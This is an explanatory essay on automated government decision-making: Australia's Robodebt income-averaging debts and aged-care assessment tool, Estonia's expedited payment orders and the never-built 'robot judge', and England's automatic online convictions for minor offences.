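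Suppose a former student owes 6,000 kroner and the authorities have no reliable record of when the debt fell due. They can use a standard assumption to fill in the date, but the student may no longer have the letter that would prove it wrong. If the ministry assumes the earliest plausible date, the assumption itself probably does the student little harm. But the later expiry date still gives the state more time to collect, even though the authorities kept the poor records.

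## Australia: welfare debts calculated from averaged income

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an assumption about welfare recipients' wages to claim money back from hundreds of thousands of people. No law allowed it to do this, unlike in Denmark, where parliament passed a law before officials could fill gaps in old debt records with standard assumptions. The Australian scheme became known as Robodebt. The Department of Human Services, which paid benefits and recovered debts, designed and ran it.

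The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, examined how the scheme came about. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later traced the emails and drafts behind it, at times almost hour by hour.

### From a tax record to a debt

Australian income support depends on what a person earns in each fortnight, and recipients report their earnings for each one. The tax office's wage records were annual. The software turned an annual figure into a debt in five steps:

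1. It took the person's wages for the tax year from the tax office's records.
2. It divided them equally among the fortnights of the year.
3. It compared this average with what the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits.
4. Where the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported.
5. If they failed to prove it, the department demanded repayment.

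Suppose a hotel employs a woman all year but has shifts for her only from July to December. She earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, or $26,000, and claims no benefit during that time. In January she claims a benefit, correctly reports that she is earning nothing, and receives $500 a fortnight until the tax year ends in June. For simplicity, assume that the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100 a fortnight.

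| Per fortnight, January to June | What happened | What averaging assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | $0 | $1,000 |
| Reduction in benefit | $0 | $450 |
| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Overpayment | $0 | $450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false overpayment comes to $5,850, out of the $6,500 she received. She owes nothing.

Some drafts of the scheme spread wages only over the dates of employment that the employer gave the tax office. If the dates were right, this would protect someone who left a job in December, but not the woman at the hotel, whose job lasted all year. The economist Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explained on Austaxpolicy that averaging is unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Averages were especially likely to be wrong for students, because the academic year straddles two tax years.

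The woman could clear herself with her payslips from July to December. But the scheme covered income as far back as 2010–11, so she might need five-year-old payslips from a hotel that had since closed. An American who receives a math error notice can at least cancel the assessment without evidence by objecting in time.

### A last resort becomes the default

Australian officials had used averaging for more than 30 years, but before 2015 they used it only after a full investigation had failed to establish what someone earned in each fortnight. Experienced compliance officers asked employers for details and talked to the recipient. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that this apparently produced few overestimates and few complaints, if any.

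It also took a lot of staff time. Comparing tax and benefit records for 2013–14 produced mismatches for 260,000 people, and the department could investigate only the 30,000 or so with the highest risk. By October 2014 it had not begun work on 866,857 mismatches from three earlier tax years.

That April, Jason Ryman, a director in the department's compliance branch, put the idea behind the scheme to colleagues by asking why the department should look for "additional verification" when the data came from a source it trusted. But a tax record can be accurate about a year and contain nothing about a particular fortnight. Officials had been gathering evidence of what people earned each fortnight. The scheme replaced that evidence with a standardisation claim, that everyone with a mismatch had earned their wages evenly across the year, and left each recipient to disprove it.

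The department planned to keep the old investigations for the highest-risk cases and use averaging for the rest. This gave the least investigation to the people with the least evidence against them. Andrew Whitecross, an official at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy and law, warned that small discrepancies were unlikely to reflect misreporting.

Human Services had some evidence of its own from late 2014, when its staff applied averaging to records from 2010–11 and 94% of the cases produced a debt. Another internal document recorded that averaging increased debts by 13.06%. That is a net figure, so it could include people whose debts came out too low as well as people who owed nothing. The department's lawyers had suggested in July that letters mention a "possible debt" without giving an amount, but Ryman thought this would defeat the purpose.

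### The advice and the $1.2 billion

On 7 November 2014, a week after a colleague asked, policy staff at Social Services replied that averaging income "does not accord with legislation". They could not see how anyone could defend the resulting debts in a tribunal or court. A department lawyer was more cautious on 18 December, writing that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", but nobody passed this advice to Human Services before Christmas.

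Staff at Human Services read the law differently. They believed that a section of the Social Security Act let them average income, and that the only obstacle was a policy of treating this as a last resort. Their belief may have been sincere, but they avoided testing it. When a colleague drafted a question for the department's own lawyers in January 2015, Ryman told her to hold it because "we are very safe".

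By then Scott Morrison, who became Minister for Social Services on 23 December, had asked for ways to protect welfare spending against fraud and error. A draft brief in January estimated that averaging would bring in $1.2 billion, more than enough to cover the cost of all the other proposals. Spread over 866,857 people, this is about $1,400 each, which would not pay for much investigation of each case.

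Whitecross objected by telephone on 22 January that averaging could at most flag a possible discrepancy, and only for people who had been on benefits for the whole period covered by the tax data. That condition would have protected the woman at the hotel. According to Whitecross, Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager in charge of the proposal, did not dispute the criticisms. Withnell replied that the department lacked the staff to collect the evidence, and that it would not reach the forecast $1.2 billion if it left out small discrepancies and people who had been on benefits for only part of the period. The forecast therefore relied on the cases where averaging was least reliable. As with American estimates for new math errors, every wrong debt that someone paid would count as a saving.

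That afternoon Withnell removed the references to averaging and to new legislation from the draft. The brief Morrison signed on 20 February did report Social Services' advice that the law would have to change, but did not mention averaging. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, testified that her counterpart at Human Services then told her Morrison wanted the scheme without legislation.

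On 27 February, Withnell told two Social Services officials that a revised proposal would not use averaging to calculate debts. He then had the explanation of averaging deleted from the Cabinet proposal. The new text said the scheme would "not change how income is assessed", and the checklist at the end said it needed no legislation. On 4 March, Social Services' lawyers advised that at least some amendments were necessary. An official passed on this advice, but Human Services did not add it to the proposal. A Cabinet committee approved the measure on 25 March 2015, and the department then built the scheme around averaging.

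A few officials at Human Services chose the rule, and the ministers who could have rejected it approved a document that didn't mention it. In the Danish study by Plesner and Justesen, it became unclear who was responsible, although the busy people involved were hiding nothing. In Australia, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services, and classed this as serious corrupt conduct. It cleared Morrison of corrupt conduct.

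Holmes found that Morrison had taken the proposal to Cabinet without the necessary information and had failed to ensure that it was lawful, as The New Daily (2023) reported. She accepted that his department should have told him about the legal problems. Morrison expressed regret for the scheme's "unintended consequences". In her preface, which Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reproduces, Holmes described how far public servants went "to oblige ministers on a quest for savings".

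### Who could have stopped it

The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and then expanded. By the end of 2016, critics were publicly questioning the accuracy and legality of averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry, and Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve it.

Social Services gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice together with newer, more favourable advice. The Royal Commission found that, in the accompanying explanation, the department falsely claimed that the 2014 advice concerned a different proposal. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme complied with the law, and it resumed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, which it also classed as serious corrupt conduct. It did not refer her or Withnell for prosecution because there was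 too little evidence admissible in a criminal court.

Recipients could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal. The policy staff had predicted in 2014 that Social Services could not let an averaged debt reach a tribunal, and that the scheme might discourage people from appealing. A recipient who won an appeal could get their own debt cancelled without stopping the scheme. The Royal Commission later recommended that the departments tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raised significant legal issues, and that the tribunal publish its decisions in those cases.

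The government stopped raising debts on averages alone in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General, one of its most senior legal advisers, advised in September that aspects of averaging did not comply with the law. The policy staff had reached the same conclusion almost five years earlier.

Counts of the people affected vary. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the first class action settlement in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. Albanese's 2023 government statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, put the number of victims at more than 500,000. Some recipients went without food and some took their own lives, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

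Under the first settlement, the government agreed to repay $751 million and add $112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. The Royal Commission had not yet uncovered what officials knew. Lawyers for the recipients appealed in September 2024, and a year later the government agreed to pay a further $475 million in compensation. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) also provides for up to $60 million in administration costs and $13.5 million in legal costs. The Federal Court approved the deal on 23 June 2026.

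About 125,000 people had registered for a share, or an average of $3,800 each before any deduction for the company that financed the case. The New Daily puts the total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, twice what the scheme was supposed to raise.

### Did the software change the law?

Years before Robodebt, the American legal scholar Danielle Citron argued in *Technological Due Process* (2008) that writing software can change a legal rule without anyone having adopted the change. American law requires notice and a chance to be heard for decisions about individuals, and usually lets the public comment on general rules. Citron argues that benefits software both decides individual cases and makes general rules, without the safeguards for either. Programmers routinely alter a rule when they translate it into code, and the altered rule then applies to everybody. They have no authority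 to make policy, and the public cannot see what they have done. A hearing officer who believes that computers rarely make mistakes is also unlikely to notice the change.

Robodebt's software applied an income rule that Parliament never voted for. Under the Social Security Act, income counted in the fortnight when a person earned, derived or received it. The software instead assigned each fortnight an equal share of the year's wages unless the person proved otherwise.

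The cause was different, because no programmer had misunderstood anything. Officials had planned to use averaging before anyone built the system, and another department had told them it was unlawful. An auditor who compared the code with those plans would have found that it worked as intended. Finding the fault required comparing the plans with the Act, which policy staff did in a week without seeing any code.

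Citron also warned that agencies would come to prefer rules that are easy to program, even when there are good reasons for subtler ones. She reports that IT specialists in Massachusetts had talked officials out of benefit policies that would be expensive to automate. This warning fits Robodebt better. The law required working out a person's income for each fortnight, which the drafts describe as "the current cumbersome process".

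The government could have asked Parliament to change the rule openly, as Denmark does. But the backlog concerned past years, so Social Services would have needed retrospective legislation, which Whitecross thought was "pretty fatal". His colleague Murray Kimber called the department's lawyers, who informally doubted that it would stand up. Britain's Parliament did legislate retrospectively for HMRC's notices, but that changed who could issue a penalty, not how to calculate it. An Australian law would have had to create debts for people who had received the right amount.

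### Rules for the next system

The Royal Commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions. Affected people would have a clear way to seek review, departments would explain their systems in plain language, and independent experts could examine the business rules and algorithms. A public body would monitor and audit the systems.

Its recommendations on budget proposals more directly address what went wrong in 2015. Each proposal should state whether it needs new legislation to be lawful, and the legal advice should go with it to other agencies and Cabinet ministers. The statement has to be separate from any advice on whether the government may spend the money. In March 2015 the government's solicitors had advised that the spending needed no legislation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission thought Human Services officials might have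 misread that advice as covering the scheme itself. The budget recommendations are now in force.

The government accepted all 56 recommendations it counted, some only in principle, according to the Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The Attorney-General's Department consulted the public on a framework for automated decision-making from November 2024 to January 2025, but in July 2026 the government was still giving the Attorney-General the task of developing it, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported. Independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own version that September, described in her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

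Some narrower rules already apply. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026), for departments that want a bill drafted, states that a system needs express legislative authority to make an administrative decision under legislation. The office's companion note, *Automated decision making* (2025), warns that Senate committees will ask whether the decision is discretionary or evaluative, such as whether someone has made reasonable efforts. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must include key details about automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *What is ADM?* (2025).

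Robodebt might well have passed the committees' question, since dividing a year's wages into equal parts involves no discretion. A requirement for express authority is more useful here, because meeting it would have meant writing averaging into a bill, where members of parliament could see it.

### Aged care: an assessor who cannot disagree

Australia's current dispute over automation concerns a system whose rules are in legislation. Since 1 November 2025, trained assessors have assessed older people who want government-funded help at home and entered the findings into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool. An algorithm then assigns one of eight levels of ongoing funding, and the assessor cannot override the result.

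Formally, the tool only supports a decision made by a person. According to internal notes in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026), officials called assessment delegates choose the level but must follow the method that the rules prescribe. In practice, they sign a result they have no power to change, much like the Dutch student grant officials who pressed a button to accept the computer's proposal.

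Assessors had expected more freedom. HelloCare (2025) reports that a May 2025 guide allowed them to accept or adjust the tool's result. But *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate inquiry heard the government had decided to remove this override in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, about a year before the guide. Lynda Henderson, who served on the working group that helped design the tool, told HelloCare (2026) that the outcome betrayed what the group had intended.

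There is a reasonable case for a fixed formula, which can stop two assessors from giving different amounts to people with the same needs. Consistency across the country was one of the tool's aims. The department also stresses that the tool follows published rules and is not artificial intelligence. When the independent MP Monique Ryan asked in parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care", the minister, Sam Rae, answered that the algorithm relies on what assessors document (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*).

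The department has blamed inappropriate results on what assessors enter. Ryan replied that the department had "missed the point", according to The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong*. Wrong entries may well explain some of the complaints, but correct entries can also produce an inappropriate result if the formula gives too little weight to something that matters for the person being assessed.

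Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that requests for review have risen nearly sixfold. The rise is a sign of dissatisfaction, but it does not measure the error rate, because a new programme and bad publicity would also lead more people to ask. To estimate the error rate, the department could ask experienced assessors to classify a random sample of people without seeing the algorithm's answers, then examine the cases where the assessors and the algorithm disagree.

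In June 2026 the opposition senator Anne Ruston put forward a bill to restore the override (HelloCare, *Coalition vows to give aged care assessors the power to overrule*, 2026). The department chose a smaller change. Assessors will be able to reopen an assessment and amend what they entered, but still not overrule the result, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT 'fix' labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. This helps assessors who have made a mistake, but those who got everything right and still think the level is too low may be tempted to change a true answer to get a better result.

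## Estonia: automated payment orders and the robot judge that was never built

In Estonia, a creditor can get a court order for up to €8,000 without showing the court any evidence if the debtor does not object. This expedited payment order procedure has existed since 1 January 2006 and is mostly automated. It is much less famous than the "robot judge" that foreign magazines reported in 2019, which Estonia never built.

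### From online form to court order

Suppose a phone company claims €500 from a former customer, made up of €380 in unpaid bills and €120 in interest and fees. It has to apply online, and a single department of Pärnu County Court, in the town of Haapsalu, handles the application. According to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order*, an official guide, the company briefly describes the facts and the evidence it could produce in a full court case. It does not have to attach that evidence. Claims can be for up to €8,000, including interest and fees, which may not exceed the main debt. The procedure is mainly for contractual debts already due.

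The court may refuse a claim that is clearly unfounded, but it judges this from the company's own account. If the customer cancelled the contract a year ago and the company leaves that out, the court cannot tell from the application. This limit was deliberate. Margit Vutt, in an analysis for the Supreme Court, cites the explanatory notes to the original bill, under which the court grants an application without checking whether the creditor can prove the claim.

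The customer then receives a proposal for payment and has 15 days to object, or 30 if he is abroad, without having to give a reason. If he objects, the case continues in ordinary court proceedings, unless the company has asked to end it at that point. If he neither pays nor objects, the court orders him to pay, and the company can enforce the order like a judgment.

The debtor can appeal against the payment order within 15 days, but only on narrow grounds. He can show that he missed the deadline for objecting because the proposal reached him late through no fault of his own, or for another good reason beyond his control. Otherwise he has to show that the case did not meet the conditions of the procedure, that the court seriously breached its rules, or that the claim was clearly unfounded. A debtor who had a good defence but ignored the proposal will usually be too late.

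According to the Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022), software tracked deadlines and generated and sent all the documents, which needed no signature. Court officials conducted the procedure and handled some things manually, such as debtors' addresses. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) reports that the system now issues orders automatically from the information the parties supply, while people still check whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the documents have reached the debtor. A judge or assistant judge can also issue an order. Checking delivery is important because a debtor who doesn't respond may not have received the documents, for example if they went to an old address.

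Debtors may not know about the automation. Kai Härmand, a judge at Harju County Court, calls the payment order procedure semi-automated in *AI Systems' Impact on the Recognition of Foreign Judgements* (2023) and notes that readers of the courts' website could discover this only by "an educated guess". In 2026, the Oxford institute found that the official description still did not expressly mention the automation.

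The money limit has risen at least once, from €6,400 to €8,000. In a case before the Supreme Court of Estonia, a county court had applied the lower limit to an order it made in November 2013. *The new year brings changes in the expedited procedure for orders*, a note by the law firm NJORD, describes the later increase. The higher limit was in force by January 2025.

### How often debtors object

Külli Luha's *Summary of procedural statistics of the county, administrative and circuit courts* reports that the department received 51,712 cases in 2022. Luha and Rätsep's *Procedural statistics* gives a figure of 51,072 for 2023. The number fell to 47,380 in 2024 and to 31,120 in 2025, mostly because judges stopped accepting claims based on consumer loans.

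Luha, an analyst at the justice ministry, also gives the outcomes for 2025. Besides debts, the procedure covers claims for maintenance.

| Outcome in 2025 | Debt claims | Maintenance claims |
|---|---|---|
| Order granted | 21,451 (63%) | 397 (43%) |
| Moved to an ordinary court case | 7,497 (22%) | 344 (37%) |
| Dismissed | 750 (2%) | 12 (1%) |
| Closed | 4,236 (12%) | 179 (19%) |

The share of cases that moved to ordinary court proceedings is the closest available figure for the objection rate. The true rate may be higher, because a case ends if the debtor objects and the creditor has asked not to go further. People facing maintenance claims contested them much more often than debtors did. They may have had more to dispute, or a claim from a former partner may be harder to ignore than one from a collection agency.

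### The robot judge

On 25 March 2019, the American magazine Wired published an article about an Estonian project to design a "robot judge". That July, Cowan (2019) wrote in *Estonia* that Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, and his team were designing it for disputes under €7,000. Both sides would upload documents, and an AI would issue a decision that either could appeal to a human judge. A pilot on contract disputes was due to start later that year.

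As the story spread, people began to describe the plan as already carried out. Harvard International Review's *Your Honor, AI* states that the ministry and Velsberg "have developed and piloted" the software. When Härmand searched the web for "robot judge" in January 2023, she got 58.9 million results. Even her own law journal article cites a piece entitled "From Estonian AI Judges to Robot Mediators in Canada, U.K.", though only for a Canadian pilot.

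The ministry published its denial on 16 February 2022, almost three years after the Wired article. It called the article misleading and said it was not developing an AI to replace human judges in small claims or general court procedures. It wrote that the Estonian public sector had never had such a project "or even an ambition".

The ministry's denial is probably right about the project, but the misunderstanding was less one-sided than it suggests. Cowan quotes Velsberg as saying that his team had done a preliminary analysis, that the system was "already half automated", and that the discussion was about starting with "payment procedures" and later moving to larger sums. In its denial, the ministry confirmed a plan to automate payment orders and did not rule out using AI to assist judges. A plan to finish automating payment orders probably grew in the retelling into a plan to automate judging.

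Processing payment orders is a very different task from judging disputes. If a phone company's customer objects that he cancelled his contract, the payment order procedure ends, and the software does not have to assess whether he is right. A robot judge would have to read his email, compare it with the contract and decide which side's account to accept, as an AI would under some proposals for disputed small claims in England. The €7,000 figure in reports of the robot judge also does not match the payment order procedure, whose limit rose directly from €6,400 to €8,000.

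### What a money limit assumes

Velsberg told Cowan that the government would start with smaller cases and consider larger ones depending on people's confidence in the system. This common argument for a money limit depends on assumptions that simple algebra can make explicit.

Let *h* be the extra cost of having a person decide a case. The machine makes mistakes in an extra share *d* of cases compared with that person. Objections correct a share *r* of those mistakes, and each uncorrected mistake does harm worth *L*. On average, then, automation saves *h* per case and adds *d*(1 − *r*)*L* in harm. It is worthwhile overall as long as

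*L* < *h* / (*d*(1 − *r*)).

With invented values of €60 for *h*, 2% for *d* and 50% for *r*, the limit is 60 / (0.02 × 0.5), or €6,000. If objections correct only 10% of the mistakes, it falls to 60 / (0.02 × 0.9), or about €3,300. So the right limit depends heavily on how many people with a good defence object.

A legislature that sets a money limit uses the size of the claim as a stand-in for *L*. A wrong order for €500 may do about €500 of harm to a person with savings. (A court should hardly offset that harm with the creditor's gain, since the creditor was not owed the money.) Someone with €80 left until payday may miss the rent or take out another loan to pay the same order. If the total harm to them is eight times the sum, or €4,000, it exceeds the €3,300 limit and a person should look at the claim. For people in that position, the limit on the claim would be about €420.

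These people may also be less likely to object, which would lower *r* in the cases where *L* is high. Small claims are therefore low stakes only on average, and a legislature that looks only at the average will miss the people whom a wrong order harms most.

The value of *d* depends on whom the machine replaces. A court official who processes payment orders sees the same short description as the computer and no evidence. Replacing that official adds few mistakes, so *d* is close to zero and almost any limit passes the test. If the machine is compared with a judge who reads the contract, *d* may be large. But Estonia gave up the accuracy of a judge's reading when it created the procedure in 2006, regardless of whether a person or a computer issues the order. The money limit therefore has to justify deciding without evidence, which is harder to justify than using the software.

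### Silence as consent

The court accepts the debtor's silence in place of evidence and treats it as consent to the claim. There is a good argument for this, since most people who owe a phone bill know that they owe it and have nothing to tell a judge. Holding a full hearing for each of the 21,451 debt claims granted in 2025 would have been expensive and changed few results. Objecting is also easy. A debtor can stop the procedure without giving a reason or evidence, much like an American who disputes a math error notice.

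But people also stay silent because they don't understand the letter, think that objecting will cost money, or are too worried to open it. The tax office in Kassel also took silence as agreement, but it based its proposed tax assessment on data it already held, while the Estonian court bases its proposal on the claim of an opponent who wants the money.

In their article on unfair terms in consumer contracts, Kalamees and Sein (2020) note that creditors use the payment order procedure very frequently against consumers. Under EU law, courts should protect consumers who do not know their rights, which is hard to reconcile with relying on those consumers to object. At the time, Estonian courts had no opportunity to check a contract for unfair terms, either before the order or when a creditor enforced it.

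A debtor who learns of the defence later may not be able to use it. The Chancellor of Justice's *Arvamus põhiseaduslikkuse järelevalve kohtuasjas nr 5-25-26* (2025), an opinion for the Supreme Court, concludes that once a court has granted a claim in a final decision, nobody can reopen it in bankruptcy proceedings, even if it comes from a consumer loan.

### Judges send consumer loans back to court

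In 2025 the judges concluded that consumer credit claims did not belong in the payment order procedure. A court has to check that the lender made sure the borrower could afford the loan, but the application for a payment order contains no evidence that would show this. Härmand told the broadcaster ERR that, by continuing to process these claims, "we're just creating more debtors". According to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, the courts and the payment order department agreed to stop processing them for the time being.

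In the 2024 statistics, Luha attributes 48% of the debt claims the department received to consumer credit agreements. The €8,000 limit had done little to keep such claims out. Härmand (2026), in *Mida võiksime teada tarbijalaenudest?*, a talk for older people on consumer loans, puts the average loan at just over €6,700. Kalamees, Sein and Saare (2025), in *Euroopa Liidu liikmesriikide maksekäsumenetluse regulatsiooni ning Euroopa Kohtu praktika analüüs*, trace doubts about the procedure under EU law back to 2012 and describe an older restriction, introduced in 2018, that excluded excessively expensive consumer credit. But a loan with a lawful interest rate can still be far more than the borrower can repay.

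In the formula's terms, the judges had found a group of claims with a high *d*. If a judge with the evidence would reject 10% of the consumer credit claims that the procedure grants, and objections correct only a tenth of those mistakes, the €60 saving justifies automation only for claims up to about €670. These figures are also invented, because nobody has published the real error rate. Judges see the loans that reach court, which may be worse than the average loan.

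In ERR News' *Suspension of payment order processing challenges quick loan business model*, Maris Juha, another Harju judge, described small lenders who justified loans to insolvent people by pointing out that the monthly payment was less than half of the borrower's income. Some verified only income and didn't ask for bank statements. About a tenth of working-age Estonians struggle with loans, and some have dozens at once.

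The change also costs debtors money. Argo Virkebau, whose company owns a collection agency, told ERR that a lawsuit costs the debtor about 20 times as much in fees as a payment order. He has an obvious interest in the quick procedure, but he is right that a debtor who admits the debt gains little from a more expensive route to the same result.

The courts were not ready for the extra work either. In a 2026 speech, the Chief Justice said that consumer credit made up 34% of court actions in 2025, and attributed a considerable part of the growth in civil cases to the change in practice (Supreme Court of Estonia, 2026). Civil actions decided on the merits took an average of 385 days in 2025, compared with 60 for payment orders. In a letter to the justice minister, *Selgitustaotlus* (2026), the lender TF Bank complained that since 1 January 2026 all county courts had passed only very limited numbers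 of consumer credit cases to judges, and cited the constitutional right to go to court.

Judges moved the boundary a long way by changing their practice, while the money limit stayed at €8,000. Politicians are still deciding what the rule should be. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, told ERR that she wanted lenders to be unable to collect on loans they had issued improperly. Two parliamentary committees discussed bill 854 SE on 4 May 2026, and banks objected to barring claims from the procedure, according to the minutes (Riigikogu 2026). In June, parliament voted to create a register of private individuals' financial obligations, according to *Бесконтрольную выдачу кредитов притормозят* (2026) in the business newspaper Деловые ведомости. The register could prevent some bad loans before anyone has to sue over them.

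The EU Court of Justice may settle the matter first. In a pending case, C-572/26, which EU Law Radar describes, a national court asks what to do if its law does not let it check creditworthiness in payment order cases. It might have to disregard the national rules that allow consumer credit claims into the procedure.

### Plans for other decisions

Estonia has no general law on automated administrative decisions comparable to Germany's section 35a. The justice ministry drafted a plan to regulate algorithmic systems, and a bill (634 SE) to amend the law on administrative procedure followed. Härmand wrote in 2023 that discussion had stalled and parliament had not adopted the bill.

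The government has a development plan for the courts covering 2024 to 2030. According to the Oxford institute's summary, AI takes over routine tasks such as translation and transcription in the first phase. In the second, it helps to manage simpler procedures and draft decisions, especially in standardised cases. Judges keep final responsibility. In July 2025, Viljar Peep, who manages the reform at the justice ministry, said tailor-made AI tools for lawyers were still at a very early stage.

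Chief Justice Villu Kõve went further in 2020. He thought AI might handle some matters from beginning to end, at least "standard matters precluding discretionary rights", with people involved only in disputes or appeals. Under this approach, cases can be automated if they are alike, require no discretion and can be reviewed by a person on request, which describes the payment order procedure fairly well. But consumer loans would also have looked like standard matters in 2020, because the contracts are much alike and usually become unlawful because of facts about the borrower that do not appear in the claim.

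The constitution may also limit which decisions can be automated. In 2014 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let assistant judges set the costs of a civil case, according to the amendment history in Riigi Teataja's *Code of Civil Procedure*. If a legally trained assistant may not do that, it is hard to see how a program could be allowed to decide who wins. Ellex's *Robot judge* summarises an article by the lawyer Karl Joonas Kendla, who argues that the "monopoly of justice" reserves judicial decisions for human judges and that any AI in that role would need strict safeguards.

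Latvia plans to introduce its own system-generated payment orders. In October 2025, Madara Rieksta-Liepiņa of the Latvian justice ministry emailed her Estonian counterparts (*Urgent*, 2025) to ask, on behalf of colleagues, whether Estonia had ever generated an erroneous order and how a debtor could appeal against one. Estonia's published statistics don't show whether any orders were wrong, because they count applications granted and refused, and a wrong order that nobody contests counts as granted. To find out, the court could ask creditors for the evidence behind a random sample of granted orders and have a judge read it.

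## England: small disputes, minor offences and consent to a machine's decision

An Estonian debtor can lose a case by staying silent, but in England and Wales, Parliament has passed a law that lets a computer convict people of minor offences only if they plead guilty and agree to it. In 2026 two of the country's most senior judges, Sir Geoffrey Vos and Lord Briggs, discussed whether machines should decide civil disputes. Both thought this would require some kind of consent. Vos was mainly concerned with the parties' consent, and Briggs with the public's.

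### From ticket inspector to conviction

Suppose an inspector finds a passenger on a train without a ticket. Under the *Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022* (2022) and the court rules that go with it, her case could run like this:

1. The prosecutor sends her a written charge and offers her automatic online conviction.
2. She has 15 working days to respond. If she accepts, she pleads guilty online and agrees to both the conviction and the penalty.
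3. She has another five working days to change her mind.
4. At the end of the fifth day she has a criminal conviction, which the law treats as if a magistrates' court had made it.
5. An electronic notice tells her what she owes and gives her 28 days to pay.

Draft regulations from 2023 set the fine for this offence at £66. A 40% surcharge would have added £26.40 and compensation for the fare up to £10, making a maximum of £102.40 before prosecution costs. The prosecutor sets those costs and also decides the compensation, up to the £10 limit. It is odd to let one side of the case set part of what the defendant pays when no judge is involved.

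No magistrate sees the case before the conviction takes effect. The only individual human judgement is the prosecutor's decision to make the offer. Afterwards, a magistrates' court can cancel a conviction or change a penalty that it considers unjust. A single magistrate can cancel a conviction, but only a larger bench can refuse to do so, after the parties have had a chance to attend. This review is more careful than most that are available on request, but it still depends largely on the convicted person knowing that something went wrong.

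### Three offences, and plans for more

The Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, chooses the offences through regulations that both Houses of Parliament must approve. The *Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980*, which now contains the procedure, limits the choice to offences that only magistrates' courts try and that cannot lead to prison.

The government started with three offences: travelling on a train without a valid ticket, doing the same on a tram, and fishing without a rod licence. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Magistrates’ Courts Act 1980 (Automatic Online Conviction)*, it chose them because they met the conditions in the Act, were straightforward and common, and had enough past sentences to set a standard penalty with confidence.

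The last reason is a claim about standardisation, and it supports automating the penalty less well than automating the finding of guilt. Legal Futures' *Computer says 'guilty'* reports that Kent Law Society objected to including rail fare offences because the system would treat people who couldn't afford a ticket like those who chose not to buy one. The ministry answered that the procedure would cover offences such as failing to show a ticket, where nobody has to prove dishonesty. That makes guilt easy to establish, but it doesn't help determine how much the passenger can afford to pay.

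Magistrates normally adjust a fine to the offender's means. Suppose they would fine a well-paid commuter £150 and a passenger on benefits £40. If both accept the online offer, both pay £66. The government's impact assessment acknowledged that people on higher incomes could reduce their penalty this way. In the ministry's early design, set out in an *Online convictions flow chart*, anyone who wanted to give mitigating facts or details of their income would go to a single magistrate instead. The passenger on benefits would therefore do better to refuse the offer, but she would have to know that her income affects the fine.

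The ministry expected the list to grow. Local Government Lawyer's *MoJ to press ahead with online conviction plans* reported that certain road offences would follow if the first three went well. The later memorandum promised a review within two years "with a view to expanding the number of offences", so the review favoured expansion from the start. The ministry expected the first three offences to cost it £168,000 in lost income and hoped for savings as it added more, so the scheme needed a longer list to pay for itself.

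### What the Lords wanted to know

The government had consulted on the idea in 2016, when most respondents agreed and 20% did not, some of whom disliked having no judge involved. According to *Judicial Review and Courts Bill Part 2 Criminal Procedure HoL Second Reading* (2022), a briefing by the law reform charity JUSTICE, a first bill fell because of the 2017 general election, and the government revived many of its measures in the bill that became the 2022 Act.

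Hansard's *Committee (2nd Day)* (2022) records the House of Lords' committee debate on the procedure on 24 February 2022. Several members feared that people would plead guilty for convenience. Baroness Jones, a Green, had argued that the main savings would come from people who should have pleaded not guilty. Lord Ponsonby, a Labour member who sits as a magistrate, pointed out that even a minor conviction for fare evasion can affect the sentence if the person is convicted of it again, because the next magistrate can see the earlier conviction.

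Lord Marks, a Liberal Democrat, also noticed that the law treats an online plea as coming from the accused if it appears to come from them, so a vengeful neighbour could plead guilty in someone else's name. The minister, Lord Wolfson, replied that people could already send in false pleas, and that the new system would ask for a case number, postcode and date of birth. Many neighbours could find out the last two, so the protection depends largely on the case number.

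Ponsonby proposed requiring a health assessment and a lawyer for everyone who used the procedure. Both would have protected people, but a lawyer could easily cost more than a £66 fine, and then hardly anyone would use the procedure. Jones's suggestion of pointing defendants to independent legal advice was more practical. Wolfson promised that defendants would see the evidence, the full cost and the consequences before agreeing. In its *Briefing on the criminal justice aspects of the Judicial Review Courts Bill* (2021), the charity Transform Justice doubted that people would have enough information or legal understanding to make an informed choice. It also expected few defendants to participate effectively, judging by the existing procedure in which one magistrate decides cases on the papers.

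Marks wanted an independent review before the procedure began. Wolfson thought its effects could be judged only once it was running. A limited trial with outside evaluators would have addressed both concerns.

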